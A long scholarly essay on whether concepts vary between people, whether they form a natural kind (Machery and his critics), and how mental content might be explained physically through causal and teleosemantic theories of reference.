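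Marti and colleagues then grouped people whose answers were alike. Using more groups predicts the answers better but explains less, so their statistical model balances accuracy against simplicity. It also allows for the 12 per cent of answers that changed. To estimate how many groups they had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology. If a naturalist sees many species only once, there are probably many more that she has not seen. In its basic form, the method adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of groups found, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two, and makes a small correction for sample size. Ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, would suggest about 14 in the population.

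In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as "Is a finch smart?", for two animals or two politicians each.

| Measure | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Variants found from similarity judgements | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Variants found from features | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two people share a variant | 14–70% | 13–33% |

The estimates for the whole population ranged from 6 to 50 variants in the first experiment and from 6 to 66 in the second. People were also largely unaware of the differences. Across most levels of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

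Marti and colleagues support their conclusion with the match between the two experiments, reporting a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the numbers of variants that each method found for the various words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers in a similar range. If one method found 5 variants of FINCH and 13 of WHALE, and the other found 13 and 5, the score would still be 0.67. The better evidence is that both methods found several groups for every word.

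The exact number of variants is less informative, because it depends on the questions asked. Marti and colleagues say that more questions, or questions about odder cases, would probably reveal more variants. They also tested reliability only within a single session, so some of the differences may come from moods or passing associations that would change within a week.

The variants could be different conceptions of the same concept, in the terms of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Two people who disagree about this are still disagreeing about seals, and they could share a concept despite their different conceptions, like Burge's patient and his doctor. Marti and colleagues also accept that some of the disagreement could be about the word "graceful".

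### Comparing people, brains and machines

Neuroscientists use a method called representational similarity analysis, which closely resembles Laakso and Cottrell's. They show someone a set of pictures, record the pattern of brain activity each one produces, and tabulate how different every pair of patterns is. They can then correlate this table with one from another person, from similarity judgements or from an artificial network.

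In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly asked a language model and a model that also takes images to pick the odd one out of three objects. From 4.7 million judgements covering 1,854 objects, they derived spaces with 66 dimensions, many of which people could easily interpret. These spaces partly matched activity in regions of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

A match like this does not show that the two systems work in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrate how researchers comparing complex systems can draw mistaken conclusions about mechanisms from such a match. Suppose all the dogs in a set of photographs are on grass and all the teapots are on tables. One system might sort the photographs by object and another by background, yet their tables of distances would look much the same. Researchers would need photographs of dogs on tables and teapots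 on grass to tell the systems apart.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the geometry matters. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) point out that a table of distances already ignores what individual neurons do. They explore discarding more detail and keeping only the topology, which is roughly which items are neighbours. A good description of a brain region should ignore noise and differences between individual brains, but still distinguish regions that do different things. This raises the question of uniqueness again, because if only neighbourhoods matter, saying that DOG is twice as far from TEAPOT as from WOLF goes beyond the facts, much as saying that diamond is ten times as hard as talc does.

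### What would validate a measure of distance?

Many researchers now take distances from embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words or texts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, object that social scientists often rename such a distance "novelty" or "creativity" without checking that it measures anything of the sort. An embedding mixes the feature of interest with others, such as topic, style and length. Even if we could separate them perfectly, both would contribute to the straight-line distance between two texts:

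distance² = (difference in the feature of interest)² + (difference in everything else)²

Suppose two vets think of dogs in much the same way, but one writes a textbook and the other a poem. If their texts differ by 1 in what they convey about dogs and by 3 in style, the distance between them is √10, or about 3.2. The texts of a vet and a breeder who disagree more about dogs but write in a similar style might differ by 2 and 1. The distance between those texts is √5, or about 2.2, which is smaller even though the two vets agree more about dogs.

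Li and colleagues add that straight-line distance, or the more popular cosine measure, may not be the right function for a given purpose. They recommend checking whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, whether it changes when only the style changes, and whether it predicts anything that style and topic do not. They also suggest rewriting a text to remove the feature being measured, as a baseline. Nosofsky's experiment passes a test of this kind, because a map made from one task predicted behaviour in another. Few maps of abstract concepts have passed such a test.

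### Same structure or same content?

Even a well-validated distance might not show that two states have the same content. Judgements of weight and judgements of loudness each form a line that starts at zero. If Ines lifts ten parcels and listens to ten notes, the distances between her weight judgements might correlate perfectly with those between her loudness judgements, but her thought that a parcel is heavy is not about a sound. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such mismatches by labelling each point with the colour sample that produced it. They use these labels, which come from the causes of the activity and not from the distances, to match points in one network with points in another.

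Similarity structures can sometimes be matched without these labels. In a study reported in 2025, Genji Kawakita and colleagues used a computer to find the best match between two groups' similarity judgements for 93 colours, without any information about which colour was which. It matched red with red and blue with blue for groups with typical colour vision, but failed to align these groups with colour-blind people. The method works because the space of colours is asymmetrical. Yellow is closer to white than blue is, so rotating or flipping the colour circle spoils the fit. Weights lie along a single line, which gives less structure to use for matching. The researchers also knew from the start that both sets of judgements were about colours.

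A map also leaves out the thinker's surroundings. Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth would make the same similarity judgements, so WATER would have the same position on both their maps, even if Putnam is right that they are thinking about different liquids. Conversely, a vet and a small child may put DOG at very different distances from WOLF, although both are thinking about dogs.

Fodor and Lepore go further and doubt that similarity of content could replace sameness of content at all. A comatose Nixon on his deathbed is similar to a dead Nixon, but "Nixon is dead" is not true of him. An imitation diamond may be very like a diamond, but it will not satisfy someone who wants a diamond. These examples show that a thought's truth conditions have to be more definite than "something like this", but they do not show that distances are useless. Two triangles can have exactly the same shape even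 though other triangles have nearly that shape. Similarly, contents could be the same or different and also be nearer or farther apart.

By 1998 Churchland held that the content of a point depends on both its position among other points and its causal relations to features of the world. Fodor and Lepore ask why he still needs the positions. If a dimension represents redness because of its causal relation to red things, then DOG could represent dogs because of its causal relation to dogs, wherever it is on the map. A defender of maps can answer that positions explain what Ines does with the concept, such as which animals she mistakes for dogs and what she expects of a wolf she has never met. That is a good reason to measure positions, but they explain her conception of dogs, which she could revise a great deal and still think about dogs.

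## Are concepts a natural kind?

A similarity map treats Ines's conception of dogs as a single thing, but she knows about dogs in several ways. She knows what most dogs are like, she remembers Bruno and her aunt's terrier, and she knows that a puppy has dogs for parents even if it looks like a bear cub. If these bodies of knowledge have little in common, results about one may not carry over to the others. The word "concept", as psychologists use it, might then cover a mixture, as "jade" does.

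### What makes a class a natural kind?

A chemist who finds that one piece of pure gold melts at 1,064°C can expect every other piece to do the same, because all gold atoms have the same number of protons. We can't generalise from one piece of jade to all others in this way, because jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite, with a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, or nephrite, with a density of about 3. No property shared by all jade explains either density.

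Most participants in the debate about concepts use an account of natural kinds that goes back to the philosopher Richard Boyd. Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, quotes the version that Edouard Machery adopted. On this version, a class is a natural kind if its members tend to share a large set of scientifically relevant properties because of some causal mechanism, and if it is the largest class of which this is true.

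"Tend to" allows for exceptions, such as a dog with three legs. Requiring a causal mechanism rules out coincidences. If every coin in Ines's pocket happens to be shiny, we have no reason to expect the next coin she puts there to be shiny. The gold in Ines's house is not a kind of its own, because the rest of the world's gold shares its properties for the same reason.

### Machery's argument

Machery's *Précis of Doing without Concepts* summarises the case he made in a 2009 book, beginning with a definition meant to capture how psychologists use the word "concept". A concept of dogs is a body of knowledge about dogs that we keep in long-term memory and use by default when we classify things as dogs, reason about them or understand sentences about them. Knowledge is default if it comes to mind in every context, which it usually does quickly and automatically. Anything else we know about dogs,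 such as the price of a rabies vaccination, is background knowledge.

Machery's concepts are therefore closer to what we have been calling conceptions than to constituents of thought, as he explicitly says. He thinks philosophers use "concept" for whatever allows people to have beliefs and desires about dogs, and that many of their disputes with psychologists are empty as a result.

Machery argues that default knowledge exists by pointing out that people readily agree that a cheetah can outrun a man, without thinking of newborn cheetahs or cheetahs carrying 100 pounds. He also cites a 1982 experiment in which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou timed people as they confirmed that things had certain properties. People took about as long to confirm that skunks smell after reading about a skunk sitting under a willow as after reading about one stinking up a neighbourhood. But they took longer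 to confirm that a roof can be walked on after reading about a roof being renovated than after reading about one creaking under a repairman. People seem to think of the smell of skunks whatever the context, but to think of roofs as bearing weight only in some contexts.

Machery next claims that people usually have at least three bodies of default knowledge about the same category. A prototype contains statistical knowledge about what members are usually like. A set of exemplars contains knowledge about particular members, such as Bruno. A theory contains knowledge of causes and functions.

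Prototypes, as in Gärdenfors's theory, explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others. As Khalidi recounts in his chapter of *Cognitive Ontology*, Eleanor Rosch asked students in California to rate from 1 to 7 how well various fruits matched their idea of a fruit. They rated oranges as more typical than pineapples, and pineapples as more typical than coconuts. People are also quicker to confirm that something is a fruit if it is a typical one. If they do this by comparing the item with a list of common features, a typical fruit will match enough of them sooner.

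Exemplars explain a different pattern. People are more likely to accept something that closely resembles one known member of a category than something that moderately resembles most of them. Suppose Ines remembers three dogs and compares animals by size, coat, ears and tail. Animal A matches one of the dogs in all four respects and each of the others in one. Animal B matches each dog in two respects. If she simply adds up the matches, both animals score 6. Exemplar models usually multiply instead. If each mismatch multiplies the similarity to a remembered dog by 0.2, the totals are:

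- Animal A: 1 + 0.2³ + 0.2³ = 1.016
- Animal B: 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12

Animal A now seems far more like a dog than animal B does. But both animals would get the same total score under a prototype based on how many of the dogs had each feature.

Theories explain judgements that go against appearances. Frank Keil told children about animals that neighed, ate hay and carried riders, but had the insides of cows and cows for parents and offspring. Most of the younger children said the animals were horses, and most of the older ones said they were cows. When he described a raccoon that someone had shaved, dyed black with a white stripe and fitted with a smelly sac, younger children mostly called it a skunk and older ones a raccoon. Machery cites a 2000 study of adults who worked as landscapers, taxonomists or park workers. When these experts judged how far a fact about one sort of tree would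 extend to others, they often reasoned about possible causes instead of relying on how typical the trees were.

Ines could have all three bodies of knowledge and still have only one concept of dogs, with three parts. Machery therefore proposes two tests. Two pieces of knowledge belong to different concepts if retrieving one does not make the other easier to retrieve, or if they lead to conflicting judgements and the person gives neither priority. The second test does not separate the belief that grandmothers have grey hair from the belief that they are mothers of parents, because people abandon the first belief when they meet a young grandmother.

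Machery and Selja Seppälä applied the second test by asking people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20 and 80 per cent of participants accepted both sentences. Machery's explanation is that a theory of tomatoes supports one sentence, a prototype supports the other, and neither takes precedence.

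If all this is right, concepts divide into groups that differ in content, probably in origin, and often in the processes that use them. The groups share some properties, such as being stored in long-term memory, but these follow from the definition of a concept and did not have to be discovered. Machery concludes that concepts are not a natural kind. He argued for this in 2005 and defended the argument against two critics in *How to Split Concepts* (2006).

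Machery still accepts that prototypes, exemplars and theories exist, and all three meet his definition of a concept. He proposes that psychologists stop using the word "concept", because a scientific term that fails to pick out a natural kind should be dropped unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the drawbacks. According to a passage from his book quoted in *Review of Machery, 'Doing Without Concepts'*, the main benefit of dropping the word is that psychologists would see that they have to describe prototypes, exemplars and theories separately, and explain how the processes that use them work together.

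### How good is the evidence?

The sentences about tomatoes are weak evidence. The words "in a sense" encourage people to look for two senses, and Machery admits that there is no clear evidence about what people would say if those words were removed. He also tells a critic that people can both accept and reject "Tomatoes are vegetables" because "vegetable" is ambiguous. If so, the experiment may have found two concepts of vegetables instead of two concepts of tomatoes.

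The evidence that prototypes and exemplars are separate is also disputed. In one kind of experiment, people study distorted versions of a pattern of nine dots, then judge whether new patterns belong with them. They accept the undistorted original most often, even though they haven't studied it, and accept slightly distorted versions more often than heavily distorted ones. This suggests that they have formed a prototype, but exemplar models predict the same order because the original resembles all the patterns people studied. Some researchers argued that only a prototype could explain how steeply acceptance fell as distortion increased. Two of Machery's critics, Zaki and Cruz, reply that this steepness was partly due to the choice of patterns, and that a more flexible exemplar model also did better than prototype models on other data Machery cites.

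They add that a theory with three systems can fit almost any result, so we should prefer a simpler one unless the data require more. Machery answers that his theory makes predictions that simpler ones do not. If two processes disagree about how to classify something, people should be slower or less consistent. A 1991 experiment by Allen and Brooks supports this. People who had learned a rule for sorting imaginary animals still had trouble with a new animal if it looked much like one they had seen in the other group. But the experiment shows a conflict between exemplars and a rule, and Machery doubts that people have such rules for natural categories.

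Theories might not be separate either. *A Response to Machery's Response*, a blog post by one of his commentators, suggests that theories may be prototypes with additional information. Machery points to research on induction, where people sometimes compare things by similarity and sometimes reason about causes. This is a real difference in process, but the tasks also differ. Khalidi notes that evidence for prototypes mostly comes from quick judgements with little context, while evidence for theories mostly comes from tasks in which people can deliberate and explain their answers.

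Machery himself thinks that when people combine concepts, a single process draws on prototypes, exemplars and theories together, which limits how different the three groups can be. For example, we need to know something about engines and experts to see that an engine repair is a repair to an engine, while an expert repair is a repair by an expert. So the experiments give good reason to think that people store several sorts of knowledge about dogs, but they do not show that each sort is a separate concept.

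### Löhr's objection to stable knowledge

Löhr rejects the assumption that concepts must be stable and independent of context. On his reading, Machery makes this assumption because stable knowledge would explain why people behave so regularly, and because psychologists use the word "concept" for such knowledge. Löhr answers that people would behave just as regularly if some information, such as that dogs bark, were merely easy to retrieve in most contexts. And leading psychologists, including Barsalou and Rosch, now think that people put together the knowledge they need afresh in each situation.

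Context does make a difference. Khalidi describes a brain-imaging study in which words for objects produced more activity in motor areas when people attended to how they would use the objects than when they attended to their colours. Machery can accept this, because he thinks we retrieve the default knowledge first and then adapt it to the situation. He also argues that some of the supposed evidence for variation is irrelevant. In one experiment, people judged cows and goats to be typical animals when they read about milking, but horses and mules when they read about riding. Machery replies that these are two categories, animals that people milk and animals that people ride. And when Barsalou asked people to rate typicality on two occasions, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 between different people.

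Dropping the requirement of stability would admit more sorts of knowledge and make the class of concepts even more mixed. For concepts to be a natural kind, something must still unite them. Löhr proposes the way memory connects pieces of information and makes them available when we need them. He argues that this organisation, rather than the type of content, explains how we classify things. For example, someone who has stored the false belief that barking animals are cats will still recognise dogs if that belief never comes to mind at the wrong moment.

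This example shows that content has no effect unless we can retrieve it, but has a large effect once we do. If the belief about barking cats came to mind whenever Ines heard a bark, she would call Bruno a cat.

Löhr's point about deliberation is more persuasive. Someone who calls tomatoes both fruit and vegetables can decide on reflection that they are really fruit that shops keep with the vegetables. The two pieces of knowledge are connected, even if people don't notice this when they answer quickly. Nobody's beliefs about gold and water are connected in this way. This is a good reason to say that a person has one concept of tomatoes with several parts. It is a weaker reason to call concepts in general a natural kind, because that requires many shared properties and Löhr identifies only one. His conclusion is suitably modest, since he claims only that Machery has not given a good reason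 to abandon the idea.

### Can different structures make up one kind?

Weiskopf agrees with Machery about much of the evidence in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*. His list of types of concept is longer than Machery's and includes ideals, norms and some perceptual and linguistic representations. But he thinks this variety supports pluralism, the view that there are several types of concept, rather than eliminating the word "concept". In his view, concepts are a functional kind, meaning that they belong together because of what they do. Lalumera (2010) also defends this view in *Concepts are a functional kind*.

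Clocks are a functional kind. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch have few parts in common, but both need a source of energy and something that repeats at a steady rate, because nothing could work as a clock without them. A shared function can therefore bring other shared properties with it, but it does not always do so. Machery's example is ribosomes and transfer RNA, which both help cells make proteins but do not form a single kind.

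Weiskopf argues that concepts are more like clocks. Creatures that have them can think about things that are not in front of them, combine information from different areas and form an unlimited number of new thoughts. Models of the mind that leave concepts out have failed to explain these abilities. Psychologists also speak of prototypes in vision, and without the word "concept" they would struggle to say how these differ from the prototypes people use in reasoning, which combine freely with other representations. Weiskopf adds that Machery's definition refers to "higher" cognitive abilities, and that the natural way to define these is as the abilities that involve concepts.

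Machery objects that free combination is an arbitrary requirement. Suppose a person had some prototypes that worked almost exactly like the others but could combine with only a few of them. Weiskopf would have to say that the others were concepts and these were not. This is a fair objection to a strict definition, but it is weaker if concepts are a natural kind in Boyd's sense, because members of such a kind need only tend to share the relevant properties. A prototype that combined poorly could then be an unusual concept, just as a three-legged dog is an unusual dog.

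Weiskopf also defends the older view that concepts are constituents of thoughts, which has been our working assumption. On that view, Ines could have a single mental symbol for dogs, with a prototype, some exemplars and a theory attached to it. Machery objects that this would make psychologists literally wrong when they say that concepts are prototypes. But they would only have to describe their results differently, and Machery himself asks them for a bigger change. To show that the symbols themselves were of different sorts, researchers would have to find that people acquire or combine them in fundamentally different ways, not just that different sorts of knowledge are attached to them.

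### Khalidi's case for a real kind

Khalidi thinks that particular concepts, such as ANIMAL and CAUSE, are real kinds, and that research on children shows why both origin and ability help to identify them. Three-month-old infants look longer at people who reach a goal inefficiently than at those who reach it efficiently. The researchers conclude that the infants have the concepts CAUSE, COST and GOAL, though they admit they do not know how richly infants represent these things. Other psychologists have found that training can help some six-year-olds acquire the concepts ALIVE and DEAD.

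Psychologists usually prefer to say that a young child has the concept ANIMAL but knows little about animals, rather than that the child has a simpler concept, ANIMAL*, and replaces it as they learn. Khalidi thinks they are right, because children live in the same world as adults and are learning the same language. Ability matters too. Someone who picked up the word "apple" from English speakers, but thought that apples were brown, starchy and grew underground, and could not tell them from potatoes, would not normally count as having the concept APPLE. There is no exact rule for weighing history against ability, but biologists also manage without one when they weigh ancestry against present features in classifying species.

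This helps explain why several bodies of knowledge might belong together. *Concepts: Pluralism, Etiology, and Neural Implementation*, a commentary on Khalidi's book, suggests that outside factors such as a shared history may give new reasons to prefer pluralism to elimination. Ines's prototype, exemplars and theory all concern dogs, and all come from her dealings with dogs and with people who talk about them.

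But Khalidi is closer to Machery than this suggests. He thinks psychologists and neuroscientists use "concept" for at least three different things: the abilities that developmental psychologists study, whatever produces quick judgements of typicality, and certain patterns of brain activity. He calls the abilities "concepts proper". If he is right, concepts are a real kind, but many experiments presented as being about concepts are about something else.

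Khalidi also argues that if APPLE and ORANGE are real kinds, there is no further question whether concepts in general are one. He thinks the concept APPLE stands to concepts in general as one millimetre stands to length. This comparison is useful, but it does not support the kind claim. Length is a respectable scientific property, but dogs, planks and rivers all have length, and we cannot expect what we learn about planks to be true of rivers. Khalidi goes on to say that conceptual thought involves representing things that are not currently affecting us and recombining those representations. He needs this answer to support induction, and it is very close to Weiskopf's view.

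### Do Machery's replacements have content?

Pino and Aguilera (2017) raise a different problem in *Machery's Alternative to Concepts and the Problem of Content*. Machery says that a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory can all be about dogs, but he doesn't explain what makes them about dogs. Pino and Aguilera consider the leading theories of content and conclude that none of them can explain this.

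They begin with Frege's senses. Perhaps a prototype of dogs and a theory of dogs are two ways of grasping senses that refer to the same animals. But on this approach, to grasp a sense is to have a concept, so prototypes and theories would explain how people have concepts rather than replace them.

Content might instead depend on a representation's role in thinking. But what people think about dogs varies, so the contents of their prototypes would vary too. Some philosophers reply that similar roles are enough for people to think about the same thing. This might work for two people's prototypes. But Machery insists that prototypes and theories have very different roles, so it is hard to see how similarity of role could make both about dogs.

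Machery suggests a causal theory, on which a prototype refers to dogs because the presence of dogs is lawfully connected to the retrieval of the prototype. Exemplars and theories could refer to dogs in the same way. Pino and Aguilera object that the three can have different triggers. A grandmother who looks 40 may trigger someone's theory of grandmothers but not their prototype, while a white-haired woman who has never had children may trigger the prototype but not the theory. On a simple causal theory, that person's prototype and theory of grandmothers would then refer to different groups of people.

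Machery had already replied to similar critics that classifying is not the same as referring. If Ines mistakes a wolf for a dog, her concept of a dog does not thereby refer to wolves. He could add that the prototype would respond to the right things if they were typical. Pino and Aguilera answer that good fakes are a counterexample. A piece of cubic zirconia can look like a typical diamond, so a prototype based on appearances responds to both. If a shared core of information ensured that all three bodies of knowledge were about the same thing, that core would function as a concept after all.

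Machery needs an account of content, but the objection is not decisive. Any causal theory has to explain mistakes, even one that posits a single symbol DOG, because wolves and foxes can also trigger that symbol. If content depends partly on history, as Khalidi thinks, a prototype and a theory that Ines acquired from the same dogs could both be about dogs even if they sometimes conflicted. The objection does show that dropping the word "concept" would not solve the problem of meaning, since three sorts of representation would then need contents instead of one.

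### Does measurement require a kind?

Even if concepts are not a natural kind, their content may still be measurable, because things of different kinds can share a magnitude, as dogs and planets both have mass. If DOG is closer to WOLF than to TEAPOT by the same proportion in prototypes, exemplars and theories, one scale of distance could cover all three.

They might also give different distances. Suppose that Ines's quick judgements put WHALE 2 units from SHARK and 8 from COW, while her considered judgements put it 7 from SHARK and 3 from COW. A psychologist who averaged the two sets would report distances of 4.5 and 5.5, which suggest that Ines finds whales only slightly more like sharks than like cows. That matches neither set, because she finds whales much more like sharks when she judges quickly and much more like cows when she reflects.

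The distances would still be real. In a lit fluorescent tube, the electrons have a temperature of around 10,000°C while the rest of the gas is barely warm, so physicists give two temperatures. Psychologists could likewise give one distance for Ines's prototypes and another for her theories. But they would have to stop assuming that each pair of concepts has a single distance, and they would need Machery's distinctions to find out what they were measuring.

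The three claims in the comparison with magnitudes are therefore open to different findings:

| Finding | Claim it would damage |
|---|---|
| Bodies of knowledge about the same thing share few important properties | Kind claim, if concepts are bodies of knowledge |
| People acquire and combine different mental symbols in fundamentally different ways | Kind claim, if concepts are constituents of thought |
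| Similarity judgements fit no stable distances, even with the task and context fixed | Structure claim, if the structure is one of distance |
| What people infer has no regular connection with the propositions we use to report their beliefs | Ascription claim |

A scale can also measure something other than what a concept represents. In an experiment that Khalidi mentions, people rated some odd numbers as "more odd" than others, although they agreed that a number is either odd or not. The ratings may reflect how readily each number comes to mind as an example, but they do not show that oddness has degrees, or that people think it does.

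A class can also be a natural kind without its members' contents coming in amounts. Codons, the groups of three chemical letters in messenger RNA that determine the order of amino acids in a protein, are an example. They have a similar size and structure and work by the same mechanism, so what biologists learn about some of them applies widely to the rest. Each codon has a mass and a length, but GAA doesn't specify the amino acid glutamate more strongly than GAG, which also specifies it. The number of letters two codons share doesn't settle whether they specify the same amino acid either, since GAU also differs from GAA by one letter but specifies aspartate. Biologists can still explain in purely chemical terms why GAA goes with glutamate.

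## Could content be identified with a physical property?

In a cell, a small molecule links the codon GAA to glutamate by pairing with GAA at one end and carrying glutamate at the other. Nobody has found anything comparable that links Ines's concept DOG to dogs. Aizawa (2025), in *CfP for a Symposium on Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, notes that philosophers have tried for about forty years to explain how content arises from things without content, and that no theory has won wide acceptance.

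To judge these theories, we need some idea of what would count as success. Physicists have explained temperature by the motion of molecules, and valence, which governs how chemical elements combine, by the structure of atoms.

### Temperature and valence

In a simple gas such as helium, the average kinetic energy of an atom depends only on the temperature:

average kinetic energy = (3/2) × k × T

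Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is a constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 20°C, or 293 kelvins, an atom's average kinetic energy is about 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The equation covers every other temperature the gas could have. It also explains how temperatures are related. Helium at 586 kelvins is twice as hot as helium at 293 because its atoms have twice the average kinetic energy, and nothing is colder than absolute zero because kinetic energy cannot be negative. When hot gas mixes with cold gas, the faster atoms lose energy to the slower ones in collisions until the averages are equal.

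Valence is a whole number that chemists use to work out which compounds an element will form. Sodium has a valence of +1, chlorine −1 and oxygen −2. In a simple compound the valences add up to zero, so one sodium atom combines with one chlorine atom, but two sodium atoms combine with one oxygen atom. Chemists relied on valences long before physicists explained them in the early twentieth century. A sodium atom has a single electron in its outer shell and easily loses it, while an oxygen atom has room for two more electrons and tends to gain them.

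In his 1972 article *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, Hartry Field asked what chemists should have done if they had found no physical explanation of valence. They could still have made a list: potassium has a valence of +1, sulphur has a valence of −2, and so on for every element. Every entry would be correct. But the list would not explain what potassium and sodium have in common, and chemists would have to add to it whenever they discovered an element.

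Field's target was the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth for certain languages. Hoffmann, in *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, explains that Tarski defined the truth of sentences in terms of what their parts refer to. "Bruno is heavy" is true if "heavy" applies to whatever "Bruno" names. Field considered this an achievement, and compared it to working out the valence of a group of atoms from the valences of its members. Hydroxide, for example, has one oxygen atom (−2) and one hydrogen atom (+1), so its valence is −1. But Tarski offered only a list for the names themselves, on which "France" names France, "Germany" names Germany, and so on. Field thought this explained naming no better than a list of elements and their valences explains valence. He said that if such lists were enough, we could show that witchcraft is compatible with physics by listing every witch with her victims.

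Field therefore wanted a physical explanation of reference, and he defended this demand by citing the success of a similar one in biology. If a woman has one son with haemophilia and one without, geneticists say that the two eggs carried different genes. Biologists went on to look for a chemical difference between the eggs, and the search taught them a great deal about genes. Similarly, if Ines uses "Bruno" for a dog and her aunt uses it for a cousin, some further difference between them or their surroundings should explain why.

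Davidson and the philosopher John McDowell replied that reference needs no such explanation, because it is only a theoretical device for describing the meanings of whole sentences. Hoffmann answers that even if words get their meaning from sentences, reference could both explain other things and have an explanation of its own, as atoms do. Field later gave up his argument and became a deflationist about truth, but the argument still shows what anyone who thinks reference is like valence has to provide.

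### A horse or a cow at dusk

Field hoped the explanation would be causal. On the simplest theory of this sort, Ines's concept HORSE refers to horses because horses cause her to think HORSE. Scientists could study this causal relation without knowing anything about meaning.

Suppose Ines looks over a gate at dusk, sees a cow, and mistakenly thinks there is a horse in the field. Cows at dusk also cause her to think HORSE, so on the simplest theory her concept refers to both horses and cows at dusk, and her thought is true. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory replaces "horse" with the disjunction "horse or cow at dusk". The same would happen with any other mistake, so nobody could misidentify anything.

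As with the bell and the dark clouds, the most reliable cause can be the wrong one. Ines's thought probably depends more reliably on a horse-shaped pattern on her retina than on horses. Shea adds that the more plausible content can be the condition with the weaker correlation, as when an animal reacts to a small chance of a predator. Dretske proposed counting only causes from the period when someone learns a concept. But if a cow had appeared at dusk while Ines was learning HORSE, it would have caused the same thought.

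Fodor's own solution was "asymmetric dependence". Cows at dusk cause Ines to have HORSE thoughts only because horses do. If horses didn't cause these thoughts, cows wouldn't either, because she would no longer mistake a cow for a horse. But if cows stopped causing them, perhaps because she bought a torch, horses still would. Fodor held that a concept refers to the cause on which its other causes depend in this one-sided way.

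This candidate has some advantages. The same recipe applies to horses, dogs and teapots. It would also explain how reference could be all or nothing even though the causal connections behind it vary in strength.

Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, doubts that the dependence is always one-sided. Soldiers cause people to use the word "soldier", and so do impostors. Fodor needs it to be true that soldiers would still cause people to use the word if impostors stopped doing so. But as long as "soldier" means what it does, people who claim to be soldiers will get others to use it. This would most likely stop because the word had changed its meaning, and then soldiers would not cause people to use it either. Fodor could suppose instead that people learn to recognise every impostor, but Putnam thinks this is much further from reality. His objection seems stronger for soldiers than for cows, since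 it is easy to imagine Ines with a torch.

Putnam also imagines that someone coins the word "superbillionaire" for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars, and that the few people who are that rich keep their wealth secret and never use the word. None of them causes anyone to say "superbillionaire", yet the word refers to them. Fodor could reply that his theory doesn't cover words that have definitions. Putnam answers that we would then have to interpret a language before we could tell which of its words the theory covered.

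A broader objection concerns the word "cause". When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, we blame the valve, not the lack of a hole elsewhere in the pot, although the explosion required both. Putnam argues that what we call the cause depends on our interests, and that to be interested in something we must already be able to think about it. If we instead counted everything that contributes to an event as a cause, "cat" would, by Fodor's test, refer to the past behaviour of English speakers. That behaviour contributes to every use of the word. Without it, cats would not cause anyone to say "cat", but it would still contribute to people's use of the word if the word meant something else and cats had no effect on it.

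This shows that Fodor has to specify which causes count. The point about interests is less damaging, because what geologists and engineers call a cause also depends on their interests. Putnam accepts this and concludes that human interests enter into descriptions of rocks too. But content could then be as natural as erosion, which is all that many naturalists want.

Shea identifies what seems to be the main gap: Fodor never explained why one cause depends on another. The obvious explanation is that Ines's concept means horse and a cow can look like a horse in poor light. But this explanation relies on content, which the dependence was supposed to explain. It is as if physicists had said that sodium easily loses an electron because its valence is +1.

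### What is the frog's eye for?

A heart pumps blood and also thumps. Pumping is its function because pumping helped earlier animals survive, which is partly why animals have hearts today. Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, explains how the philosopher Ruth Millikan applies this idea to thought. Something can have a function even when it fails to perform it, as a stopped heart does. Likewise, if a mechanism in Ines has the function of representing horses, it still represents horses when a cow sets it off at dusk, so her thought is false. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic, from the Greek word for purpose.

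The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark specks moving past it. The specks are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. Some state of its visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers disagree about what that state represents.

Millikan explains what the state means by how the rest of the animal uses it. Snapping helped earlier frogs only when it got food into their stomachs, so the state means something like "food there", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system responds to. It can't detect nutrients, but it is good at detecting things with a certain size, shade and movement. On her view the state represents something of that sort, so it represents the pellet correctly even though the pellet isn't food.

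Both accounts fit the history of frogs, because earlier frogs got food by detecting specks. Egan reports in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that supporters of teleosemantics have at various times proposed fly, frog food and small dark moving thing as the content of the frog's state. She objects that indefinite functions cannot fix definite contents. One could reply that the frog's state is less definite than the English words we use for it, since a frog never needs to distinguish flies from food. But this reply will not work for Ines's concepts, because she can think about flies without thinking about food.

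Teleosemantics also makes content depend on history. If an exact duplicate of the frog formed by chance, it would catch flies just as well, but on this view none of its states would represent anything. Temperature doesn't depend on history in this way, since an exact duplicate of a hot cup of tea would be just as hot. Content would be more like being a fossil, since a stone carved yesterday is not a fossil however closely it resembles one. Scientists can still study properties that depend on history, as they do with fossils, but it would be odd if content helped to explain how the frog catches flies but not how its duplicate does.

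Concepts such as HELIUM present another difficulty, because detecting helium didn't help our ancestors survive. Millikan answers that evolution gave us general mechanisms for acquiring concepts, and that these can acquire new functions. Burnston argues that this leaves unclear whether a chemist's concept refers directly to helium or to whatever fits a certain description. He suggests restricting the theory to a smaller range of concepts.

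### Shea's account

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea combines the causal and biological approaches. He starts with a system's "task functions", which are outcomes that it produces reliably and that evolution, learning or some similar process has stabilised, so that earlier successes help to explain why the system still works as it does. He then asks which "exploitable relations" with the world the system uses to produce these outcomes. One such relation is correlation, which requires only that an internal state makes some condition more probable, as the bell does with rain.

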